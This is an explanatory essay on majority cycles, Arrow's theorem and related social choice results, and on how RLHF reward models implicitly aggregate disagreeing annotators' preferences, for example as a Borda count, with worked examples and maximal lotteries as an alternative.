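# Majority cycles and randomised aggregation of human preferences in AI alignment

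## Majority cycles and the problem of one training target

A majority cycle is a set of options in which each beats the next by majority vote and the last beats the first. It can arise whenever a group votes on three or more options. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has dealt with majority cycles since the eighteenth century. They now also matter in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because developers train language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. When people disagree, developers have to combine their judgements into one training target. If the combined judgements form a majority cycle, then whichever response a developer chooses as the target, a majority prefers another.

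Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job for a start-up, and three people judge three possible responses. Response A is a long answer that weighs both sides. Response B is two sentences ending in a firm recommendation. Response C briefly declines to advise and suggests talking to someone who knows the asker's finances. Ana wants as much help as possible, so she ranks A first, B second and C last. Bob distrusts chatbot advice, especially blunt advice, so he ranks C first, A second and B last. Carla wants brevity, so she ranks B first, C second and A last.

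| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | B |
| Second | B | A | C |
| Third | C | B | A |

Ana and Bob prefer A to B, Ana and Carla prefer B to C, and Bob and Carla prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, even though each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever response the developer picks, two of the three people prefer the same other response. The rankings come from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), where the options are colours.

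The table is a preference profile, which lists every person's ranking of the available responses. The majority margin of one response over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A's margin over B is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. B has the same margin over C, and C has the same margin over A. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response head to head. This profile has none, but a small change would produce one. If Carla moved A above C and kept B on top, A would beat both B and C by two to one.

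Even without a Condorcet winner, majorities can rule some responses out. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. Here it contains A, B and C. If we add a response D in a language that none of the raters can read, they will all rank it last, so it stays outside the set. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Smith set contains only that response.

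A lottery is a probability distribution over responses, such as a one-third chance of each of three responses. The term fits language models better than elections because, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out, a language model already assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy.

The cycle can also arise when the three rankings are not equally common. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a population in which everyone holds one of these rankings, in any proportions. Only people like Carla prefer B to A, only those like Bob prefer C to B, and only those like Ana prefer A to C. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle whenever each type makes up less than half the population. With 45 per cent like Ana, 35 per cent like Bob and 20 per cent like Carla, A beats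 B by 80 to 20, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 55 to 45.

### Condorcet's observation

Pairwise majority voting goes back at least to Ramon Llull in the Middle Ages, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, but the cycle is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in a 1785 essay. Barnett's *The French Connection* translates Condorcet's example, in which 23 of 60 voters put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. On their full rankings, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25.

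Condorcet did not think this discredited pairwise voting. He advised accepting the propositions with the largest majorities first and setting aside the weakest. In the example, this means disregarding A's narrow win over B and electing B. *Condorcet's theory of voting* (Young, 1990) explains that Condorcet believed one option is objectively the best and voters sometimes misjudge which one it is. A good voting rule then picks the option most likely to be the best, given the votes, and Condorcet reached his rule by a form of maximum-likelihood estimation. On this view, a cycle is a sign of uncertainty about the facts.

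That reading suits a jury better than it suits Ana, Bob and Carla, because none of them has misjudged anything. Carla could learn everything about the long answer and still find it too long.

### From comparisons to a policy

The standard way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a reference policy, which is the model before preference training. They show an annotator two responses to the same prompt, and the annotator picks the better one. They then combine the choices of many annotators into a single dataset. In the usual formulation, each entry contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but does not identify the annotator.

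From this pool the developers fit a reward model, a learned function r that gives each response one number. The fit normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that a person prefers response y to response y′ depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Items with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states the underlying assumption that each item has a latent strength and that people's expressed preferences are a noisy reflection of it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is again maximum likelihood, and the assumption about voters is close to Condorcet's.

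The last step trains the policy π to produce responses with high scores:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with prompts x from the training set and responses y from π.

The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the objective as the distribution of responses moves away from the reference policy π_ref, and τ sets the penalty's strength. When τ is small, slight differences in score have large effects. With τ = 0.02, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies one response's odds against another by about 150 at the optimum. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that policy training can therefore magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it starts from the same logistic formula.

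If the preferences come from Ana, Bob and Carla, no set of scores can match their majorities, because r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A) is impossible. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the objective keeps the policy at the reference policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect that in practice, randomness in training would leave one response with a slightly higher score, and the model would lean towards it although nothing in the preferences favours it.

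If some pairs are missing from the data, the winner depends on which ones, so whoever chooses the pairs to show annotators can unintentionally decide the result. Pásztor and colleagues consider a dataset that contains comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C. The fitted scores then rank A first. With the two-to-one majorities of the example, the model would also predict that 80 per cent of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. If the missing comparison is A with B instead, B ranks first, and if it is B with C, C ranks first.

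### When pooling is a way of voting

Pooling annotators' preferences is statistically sound if they differ because some of them make mistakes, since independent errors tend to cancel. Standard RLHF treats all disagreement this way. According to Halpern and colleagues, it assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting preferences are noisy observations of a common ground truth. But if annotators want different things, there is no common truth for the average to approach, and fitting a single score settles a conflict between people on terms that nobody discussed. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call the result "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation" in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems also reduce each comparison to its majority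 label before fitting, so a two-to-one split is recorded as if everyone had agreed.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the choice of voting rule can decide the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and apply three voting rules to the same votes. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority, elects B. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 established that the difficulty is not limited to majority voting.

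Some of the disagreement in feedback data is clearly real. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) documents disagreement among experts who rated AI responses on mental health, and traces it to their different professional and normative frameworks, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. The same work cites DICES, a dataset of safety judgements in which demographic factors systematically predicted how annotators disagreed, a pattern that random errors would not produce.

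*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues for a third possibility besides error and conflict: some annotators have no settled preference on the question and give an answer only because the task requires one. Counting such answers as votes gives weight to opinions that nobody holds. Preferences can therefore be combined only where people have them, and developers do not yet have good tools for identifying those cases.

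Published datasets make the sorting harder. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the judgements of different annotator pools and reports that few datasets allow this. PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by 1,500 people from 75 countries, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 provides only aggregated scores, without annotator identities. MultiPref is an exception, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons.

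The missing identities are a serious loss for studying majority cycles. Suppose two-thirds of the pooled answers favour A over B, two-thirds favour B over C and two-thirds favour C over A. Ana, Bob and Carla would produce these shares, but so would a crowd of like-minded people who each answered every question at random with the same odds. Only a record of who answered what can show whether people disagree with each other or each answer at random.

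### Whose preferences count

Someone has to decide whose preferences to include before any rule can combine them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of a system for combining preferences into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out their views) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that designers have to settle all three at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out", because a collective decision about who may vote already needs voters. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

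Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants' habits. Fast driving suits the occupants, but the extra energy use and pollution affect everyone else, who had no say. The example also applies to training a separate model for each user, a tempting way to avoid choosing one training target. Personalisation may well work when users disagree about how long an answer should be, but it gives standing only to the user, which is a poor arrangement when the response affects other people.

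Who has standing can even decide whether a cycle exists. If two more people who think like Ana join the original three, A beats B by four to one and C by three to two, so the cycle disappears and A is the Condorcet winner. A recruiter who happened to draw annotators from a group with Ana's tastes would never see the cycle. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have found annotators through crowdwork platforms and contractors such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. The public can rarely check who was chosen. Citing an earlier analysis, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped disclosing who their annotators were or how they trained them. In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a written list of principles, so the question of standing applies to the people who write the list.

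Baum concludes that a designer who defers to "society" still makes ethical choices, because different decisions about standing and measurement produce different collective views. Those choices, Baum argues, may matter more than whether the system aggregates preferences at all. Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest using the methods that select representative citizens' assemblies, or letting the people whom a system affects elect the people who judge it. These methods would improve on hiring whoever is available, but they don't resolve Baum's objection, since someone must still choose which population the sample represents.

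### Three answers

After a developer has chosen a group and collected its preferences, the majority preferences may still form a cycle, and the developer still has to choose a training target. Researchers have proposed three approaches. The first is to keep fitting a single score to everyone, which under ideal conditions ranks responses by their Borda score, the average rate at which each wins against the others. The second is to train the policy towards a maximal lottery, a lottery over responses whose expected majority margin against every other lottery is zero or more, so that the policy chooses randomly among the responses in a cycle. The third is to divide probability among responses so that each group of people with similar preferences gets a share of the model's responses proportional to its size, even if a majority would outvote it every time.

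## What the impossibility theorems rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a sensible collective ranking and also meet a few conditions that look easy to satisfy. A developer who finds a majority cycle therefore cannot switch to a rule that does both. Condorcet and his successors had studied voting rules one at a time, whereas Arrow started from the properties people might want in a rule and asked which rules have them all.

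### Arrow's theorem

A rule, in Arrow's sense, takes a preference profile and returns a social ranking of the responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on such a rule:

- Unrestricted preferences: the rule returns a result for every possible profile. Three responses allow 13 rankings if we count ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and the rule has to handle all of them.
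- A complete and transitive social ranking: the result compares every pair of responses, possibly as a tie. If it places x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it places x at least as high as z.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, the social ranking places x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. If two profiles agree on that for every person, their social rankings agree on x and y as well.
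- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more responses and a finite number of people. With only two responses, a simple majority vote meets them all.

Each condition is necessary for the result. Majority voting on every pair fails only transitivity, as the example of Ana, Bob and Carla showed. Copying Ana's ranking every time fails only non-dictatorship, and a fixed ranking that ignores everybody fails only unanimity. The Borda count fails only independence. Suppose one annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. The Borda count gives four points for first place, down to one for last, so B gets 11 points and A gets 10. If the first annotator now moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins. The social ranking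 of A and B has reversed, although no annotator has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

### Why the conditions produce a dictator

One way to prove the theorem is to ask which groups can force a result. A group is decisive if, for every pair of responses x and y, the social ranking places x above y whenever all its members prefer x to y, whatever other people think. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating that step eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

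The proof first shows that a group that prevails on one pair against united opposition prevails on every pair. Suppose the social ranking places A above B when all the group's members prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. By independence, the same happens in every profile with that split. Now consider any profile in which all the group's members prefer A to C. By independence, moving B does not affect the social ranking of A and C, so we can place B between A and C in each member's ranking and above both in everyone else's. The group still prevails on A over B. Everyone now prefers B to C, so unanimity places B above C, and transitivity places A above C. The argument doesn't restrict how outsiders rank A against C, so the group prevails on that pair whatever they prefer. Similar arguments show that it prevails on all the other pairs.

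To see how a decisive group shrinks, suppose that Ana and Carla together are decisive, and that everyone has the same ranking as in the start-up example. Ana ranks the responses A, B, C, Carla ranks them B, C, A, and Bob ranks them C, A, B. Ana and Carla both prefer B to C, so the social ranking places B above C. If it also places A above C, then Ana has prevailed even though Carla and Bob both prefer C to A, so by the preliminary result she is decisive alone. Otherwise, C is at least as high as A, so B is above A. Only Carla prefers B to A, so she is decisive alone. The argument also works with groups in place of the three people, or with nobody in Bob's place.

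This step uses the profile that produces a majority cycle, so Condorcet's example is the core of the general result. But Arrow's theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee across all profiles, so a rule that fails on some profiles may still work well on the ones that occur in practice.

### Any pattern of majorities is possible

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that people with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majorities. However the winner of each pair of responses is chosen, some set of these voters has exactly those majority preferences. Arrow's theorem would matter less if they could produce only a few harmless patterns.

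McGarvey's construction adds two voters for each pair. To make A beat B among four responses, *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) gives one voter the ranking A, B, C, D and the other the ranking D, C, A, B. Both prefer A to B. They disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. The two voters therefore put A two votes further ahead of B and leave all other results unchanged. Doing the same for every pair produces the whole pattern. For a cycle among three responses, the voters are:

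| Result wanted | One voter | Other voter |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| B beats C | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| C beats A | C, A, B | B, C, A |

These six voters are two copies of Ana, Bob and Carla.

With n responses, the construction uses n(n − 1) voters. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, report that later mathematicians cut the number to the order of n/log n, the lowest order possible. Two voters cannot produce a cycle, because a majority of two is unanimous, but three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven responses. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, showed by computer search that five voters can produce every pattern on up to 12 responses, though not every pattern on 22. So a developer who finds a cycle cannot infer that the annotators were careless,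 and screening them for consistency cannot guarantee that cycles will disappear.

McGarvey's theorem covers the direction of each majority but not its size. In the construction for ten responses, each winner is ahead by only two votes out of 90. In a cycle of three responses, the smallest majority cannot exceed two-thirds. Each person's ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the shares of people who agree with each statement add up to at most two. The rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla reach the two-thirds limit.

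### A reward model is a social ranking

A reward model gives every response a number, so its ranking of responses is complete and transitive. Any procedure that turns people's rankings into a reward model is therefore a rule in Arrow's sense and must violate at least one of the other four conditions. The theorem is simplest to apply one prompt at a time, with the possible responses as the options. The options could instead be whole models, but *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that these are high-dimensional sets of parameters, which makes the classical results harder to apply.

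Standard RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives because, under ideal conditions, it ranks responses by Borda score, as Halpern and colleagues explain. An annotator can therefore reverse the order of A's and B's scores by moving B to the bottom of their ranking, without changing anyone's preference between A and B.

Arrow's theorem covers all possible preference profiles, but a developer may only want to know whether scores can match the majorities in one dataset. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), defines a reward model r as capturing the majority preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever more than half of people prefer y to y′. They show that, if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

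The start-up example has already shown that scores cannot match a cycle. Conversely, if there is no cycle, we can always find scores that match the majority preferences. Some response must be unbeaten, because otherwise we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and with finitely many responses we would eventually return to one already visited, completing a cycle. We give the unbeaten response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest. Liu and colleagues also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a developer only has to check triples. They show that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, under assumptions about how rankings vary that a later section examines.

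This result concerns the order of the responses. The Bradley–Terry model also has to match the size of each majority, which is more demanding. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, express the requirement in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer one response to another. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two scores. Going round any three responses, the differences cancel:

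(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

In the cycle with two-to-one majorities, the log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so no scores fit. Preferences can also violate the requirement without forming a cycle. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer A to C. Scores can reproduce the order A, B, C, but given the first two majorities, the Bradley–Terry model again predicts 80 per cent for A over C.

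Training may not find the right order even when one exists. After the annotator in the Borda example moves B to the bottom, the other two annotators still rank B first, so B is the Condorcet winner and the majorities form the order B, A, C, D. Scores in that order would satisfy Liu and colleagues' definition. However, A wins seven-ninths of its comparisons on average and B wins two-thirds, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons on every pair gives A the highest score. A faithful reward model is therefore possible when there are no cycles, but training one may require a different method.

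The number of distinguishable responses also depends on the model. A reward model usually converts each response into numerical features and computes a score from them. If the features miss the difference between A and C, both get the same score. The cycle then disappears from the model's data, but the model predicts an even split where two-thirds of people prefer C. Richer features remove that error but bring back the cycle, which no scores can fit. Dong and colleagues tested this trade-off on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, and found that total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

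### Two conclusions for alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule allows annotators to align a model through RLHF while treating everyone equally. Mishra also concludes, from a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that any system built this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

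Arrow's theorem gives only limited support to Mishra's claim about voting rules. The Borda count treats all annotators equally, respects unanimous preferences and returns a ranking for every profile. It fails Arrow's test only because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is hardly a requirement of democracy. But Mishra is right that reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same votes, as in the earlier profile of 23 voters. Mishra therefore recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. This is sensible whether or not universal alignment is possible.

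Sen's theorem concerns personal rights. Suppose at least two people each have a pair of options on which their own preference should settle the matter, such as the colour of their own walls. Sen proved that no rule can respect these rights for every profile and also never choose an option when everyone prefers another. In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it than leave it unread. Prude's right to refuse the book means that "nobody reads" must rank above "Prude reads". Lewd's right to read it means that "Lewd reads" must rank above "nobody reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", which completes a cycle.

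Mishra adapts this story to three statements about a political party but changes one of the rankings, which removes the contradiction. One annotator ranks "it's complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" last. The other ranks "not fascist" first, "it's complicated" second and "fascist" last. Mishra argues that individual rights place "not fascist" above "it's complicated" and "it's complicated" above "fascist". This ranking is consistent, and it matches the only preference the annotators share, which is for "it's complicated" over "fascist".

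Dropping independence does not avoid Sen's theorem, because Sen never assumed independence. But the conflict in Sen's example comes from people's preferences about each other's private affairs. A chatbot can answer each user differently, so users who care only about their own answers could in principle all be satisfied. The theorem limits what a rule can guarantee when users also have views about the answers others receive. That is a real problem, but a much less serious one than misalignment with every user.

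Conitzer and colleagues use Arrow's theorem to guide design. If developers work from rankings and want to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes, they have to weaken Arrow's independence condition. This makes many voting rules available, and social choice theorists have studied their strengths and weaknesses. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use this work to choose a rule deliberately, because pooling people's comparisons applies one by default.

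Developers could combine people's preferences in several ways. A jury could rank a few responses to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule could combine the jurors' rankings before the reward model learns from them. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how people with different characteristics would rate a response, so that developers could simulate a representative population and combine the predicted ratings. Developers could also skip preference training and simulate a vote each time a user sends a prompt, or merge several winning answers into one that lists them all. Simulated votes depend on the accuracy of the predictions, and an explicit rule still has to violate one of Arrow's conditions. The main advantage of an explicit rule is that outsiders can see which condition the developer gave up and object to that choice.

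### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Mishra's statement of Arrow's theorem lists four axioms but omits unrestricted preferences, the condition that people may rank the options in any order. The omission obscures one way to avoid the impossibility, since majority voting works well when people's preferences have enough in common. In 1948 Duncan Black studied options that can be placed along a line, as answers can be ordered by length. Each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Black proved that with an odd number of such voters, majority preferences always form a ranking, and the median voter's favourite comes first.

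Ana, Bob and Carla's preferences do not fit Black's pattern, however we arrange the three responses on a line. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) leaves the proof as an exercise. People whose preferences fit the pattern never rank the middle response last. But Ana ranks C last, Bob ranks B last and Carla ranks A last, so none of the three can go in the middle. Chatbot responses differ in length, tone, frankness and content at once, so developers have little reason to expect a single line to fit everyone's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that group deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to fitting one, but annotators who label comparisons separately do not deliberate.

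Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more information than rankings contain. Arrow excluded the strength of people's preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between individuals. Sen later showed that measuring strength within each person is not enough unless the measurements are also comparable across people. If they are, a developer can rank responses by average utility and meet versions of all five conditions. An ordinary comparison does not supply this information directly, since it records that Ana chose A over B but not how strongly she preferred it.

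Grades are a less demanding alternative. If people grade each response and we rank responses by their median grade, the comparison of two responses depends only on the grades of those two, so the method satisfies a version of independence. Suppose the three people give these grades, which match their rankings:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | acceptable | poor | acceptable |
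| B | good | poor | excellent | good |
| C | poor | good | acceptable | acceptable |

B wins, although Ana and Bob both prefer A to B. The result also depends on everyone using the grades in the same way. If Ana grades more strictly and calls B "acceptable", her ranking stays the same but all three responses tie. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover grades. But when people may apply different standards, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

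Developers who have only rankings can drop independence, as standard RLHF already does. Arrow defended the condition partly by arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. That argument is weak here, because annotators can compare any responses the developer shows them. The political scientist Gerry Mackie also objects to the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 US presidential election, independence would prevent the collective ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore from depending on voters' views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. But unlike the fixed set of candidates on a ballot, the responses in a feedback dataset are often sampled from a model. Without independence, the ranking of two responses can depend on which others the model happened to generate.

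Relaxing transitivity helps much less. Suppose we require transitivity for strict social preferences but not for ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every rule meeting Arrow's other conditions then gives power to an oligarchy. Its members prevail when they all agree, and each can veto any strict preference that goes against their own. If the rule treats everyone equally, everyone is in the oligarchy, so it ranks one response above another only when no one prefers the second. With Ana, Bob and Carla's preferences, every pair is tied.

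A lottery avoids the theorem because it returns probabilities rather than a ranking, and a language model's probabilities do not have to come from scores. *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that a maximal lottery exists for every set of pairwise comparisons, including those with cycles. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the maximal lottery gives each response a one-third chance. Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of Arrow's independence condition suited to lotteries, so a developer who accepts them can keep a form of independence that RLHF gives up. However, users who send the same prompt may receive conflicting advice purely by chance.

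## The case for fitting one score to everyone

A developer who does not want chance to decide which advice a user receives can keep the reward model and train the policy towards the highest-scoring response. This is the easiest of the three answers to adopt, because existing training systems already work this way and a reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen. It also has support from voting theory, since under ideal conditions the scores follow the Borda count, the rule that the economist Eric Maskin singles out using a weaker version of Arrow's independence condition.

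### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take a single prompt, and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of people who prefer y to z. The result assumes unlimited data, so that the model sees the true shares, and it lets each response have its own score, free to take any value. Both responses in a comparison come independently from D. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then means choosing the scores r that minimise

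L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))].

Suppose we raise the score of one response y slightly. For each opponent z, the loss changes in proportion to the share of people the model expects to prefer y to z, minus the share who actually do. At the minimum these changes cancel out, so for every y

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[P(y ≻ z)].

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, its average win rate against responses from D (a response ties with itself). The left-hand side is the average win rate the model predicts for y. The best-fitting scores therefore match every response's average win rate, even when they mispredict individual comparisons.

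The second step is to define f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))], the win rate the model would predict for a response with score t. The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. Since y's Borda score equals f(r(y)), r and the Borda score rank responses in the same order.

The argument needs a minimum at finite scores, which sometimes doesn't exist. For example, if one response wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty on squared scores. With uniformly random pairs, the penalty only adds another increasing term to f, so the ranking stays the same.

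According to Halpern and colleagues, the first equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Zermelo and several later writers assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. The theorem matters for people who disagree because it does not need that assumption. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009), and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF.

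### When the majority's favourite loses

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the result with five people who rank the colours red, green and blue. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

If everyone compares every pair, each colour takes part in ten comparisons. R wins seven, because all five people prefer it to G and two prefer it to B. B wins six and G wins two. R therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five people put B first. An earlier example showed that the Borda count can fail to select a Condorcet winner, and this one shows that it can do so even when a majority ranks that winner first.

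Solving the equations gives R a lead of about 0.3 over B, and B a lead of about 1.2 over G. The model then predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer R to B, when only 40 per cent do, and that 82 per cent prefer R to G, when everyone does. The two errors cancel, so R's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, 70 per cent. With a KL penalty of strength τ = 0.1, R's small lead multiplies its odds against B by about 21.

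If we remove G, only R and B remain, and B wins by three to two. Even with G included, R outscores B only if G makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison. In practice, those responses usually come from the model that the developer is about to train, so a high score means that a response tends to beat what this model already produces. With a different model, the same five people's preferences could produce a different winner.

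The theorem also requires every response to be compared with the same mix of opponents. If B were compared mostly with weak responses and R mostly with strong ones, each would have its own version of f, and the second step of the proof would fail. For the same reason, the missing comparisons in the earlier start-up example could put A, B or C first.

### Maskin's defence

In R's favour, nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five people rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over the depth of a response's support, so it favours compromises and marks down polarising responses. That is a reasonable aim for a product that gives the same kind of answer to millions of people. The usual complaint is that the Borda count also favours blandness, because a distinctive response that many people love and many dislike loses to one that nobody minds.

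Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, goes further and argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict. Its main practical justification is that it prevents vote splitting. Maskin's example is loosely based on the Republican primaries of 2016:

| | 40% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Trump | Rubio | Kasich |
| Second | Kasich | Kasich | Trump |
| Third | Rubio | Trump | Rubio |

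If only first places count, Trump wins because Rubio takes votes that would otherwise go to Kasich, even though 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. The Borda count elects Kasich. Maskin proposes a weaker condition that still prevents such vote splitting. It lets the social ranking of two options depend only on how each person orders them and how many other options that person places between them.

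The number of options a person ranks between two others matters because it is a clue to how strongly they prefer one to the other. Suppose an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes R, G and B. A person's utilities for them are some high, middle and low value, and each way of assigning these values to the colours is equally likely. If the person ranks G between R and B, the gap between R and B is the whole distance from high to low; otherwise it is only part of that distance. On average, people who rank G in between therefore care more about the choice between R and B. In the five-person example, the two people who prefer R to B rank G in between, and the other three don't. The Borda count gives those two a weight of two each and the other three a weight of one each, so R beats B by four to three.

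Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that handles every profile and meets this weaker condition along with four milder ones. The rule must treat all people equally, treat all options equally, and respond when an option rises in somebody's ranking. And if several groups separately arrive at the same strict ranking, the option at the top must stay there when the groups merge. Unanimity and the absence of a dictator then follow. The proof assumes a continuum of people who are never indifferent, and Maskin leaves finite populations as an open question. The merging condition is essential, because Gabriel Gendler has constructed a different rule for three options that meets all the others. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines further exceptions.

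The theorem is a strong argument for the Borda count if one accepts the weaker independence condition, but the reasoning behind that condition fits feedback data poorly. Maskin's definition of a spoiler covers only options that some voters rank first. G is nobody's favourite, yet adding it changes the winner from B to R, which most people would call spoiling. It is also hard to assume that the observer is ignorant, because a developer can read the responses. If G is nearly the same answer as R, its place between R and B is weak evidence of how strongly anyone prefers one to the other. The number of responses in between also depends on how many of each kind the model generated, so near-duplicates can change the result.

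### How much intensity the score captures

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. A response that someone desperately needs therefore counts no more than one they only slightly prefer to all the others. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The minority who need the grant lose far more from its omission than the majority gain. If people compare just two responses, one with the information and one without, there is no third response whose ranking could indicate how strongly they feel, so the reward model gives the higher score to the response the majority prefers.

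Fitting one score to everyone works better when people's differences are less systematic. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. They also prove that no deterministic method can recover this ranking for every population from pooled comparisons, so switching to another voting rule would not solve the problem. A later section covers how much average welfare each rule can lose.

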